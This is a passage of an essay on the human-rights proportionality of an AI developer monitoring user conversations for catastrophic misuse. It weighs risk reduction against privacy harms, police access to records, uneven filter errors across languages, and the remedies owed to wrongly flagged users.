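Proportionality is easy to abuse when the danger is a catastrophe, because almost any intrusion looks small beside twenty million deaths. The intrusion should instead be weighed against how much the measure reduces the risk. If monitoring lowers the annual chance of an attack on that scale from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, it prevents 4,000 expected deaths a year, which could justify quite a lot. But it may prevent almost none if determined attackers can easily switch to an unmonitored model. The European Court of Human Rights was similarly strict in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), finding a duty to decrypt messages disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for every user, not only for suspects.

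The developer also has to consider other uses of the records. Police might demand them to find a woman who had asked about abortion, or a dissident who had asked how to avoid surveillance. A filter that makes more mistakes in Arabic than in English would expose people writing in Arabic more. As the Guide advises for conflicting legal requirements, a company should check whether the conflict is as great as it first looks, and then consult the people who would be harmed.

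Benefits don't offset harms under the Guiding Principles, so a developer can't use its work on pandemics to justify keeping conversations unrelated to weapons. Monitoring that passes both tests is different, because the loss of privacy is part of what protects other people's lives. That loss still harms the 10,000 people the filter wrongly flagged. If the developer has locked a biology student out of their account or reported them to the police, it owes the student a quick way to appeal and a correction to anyone it told.
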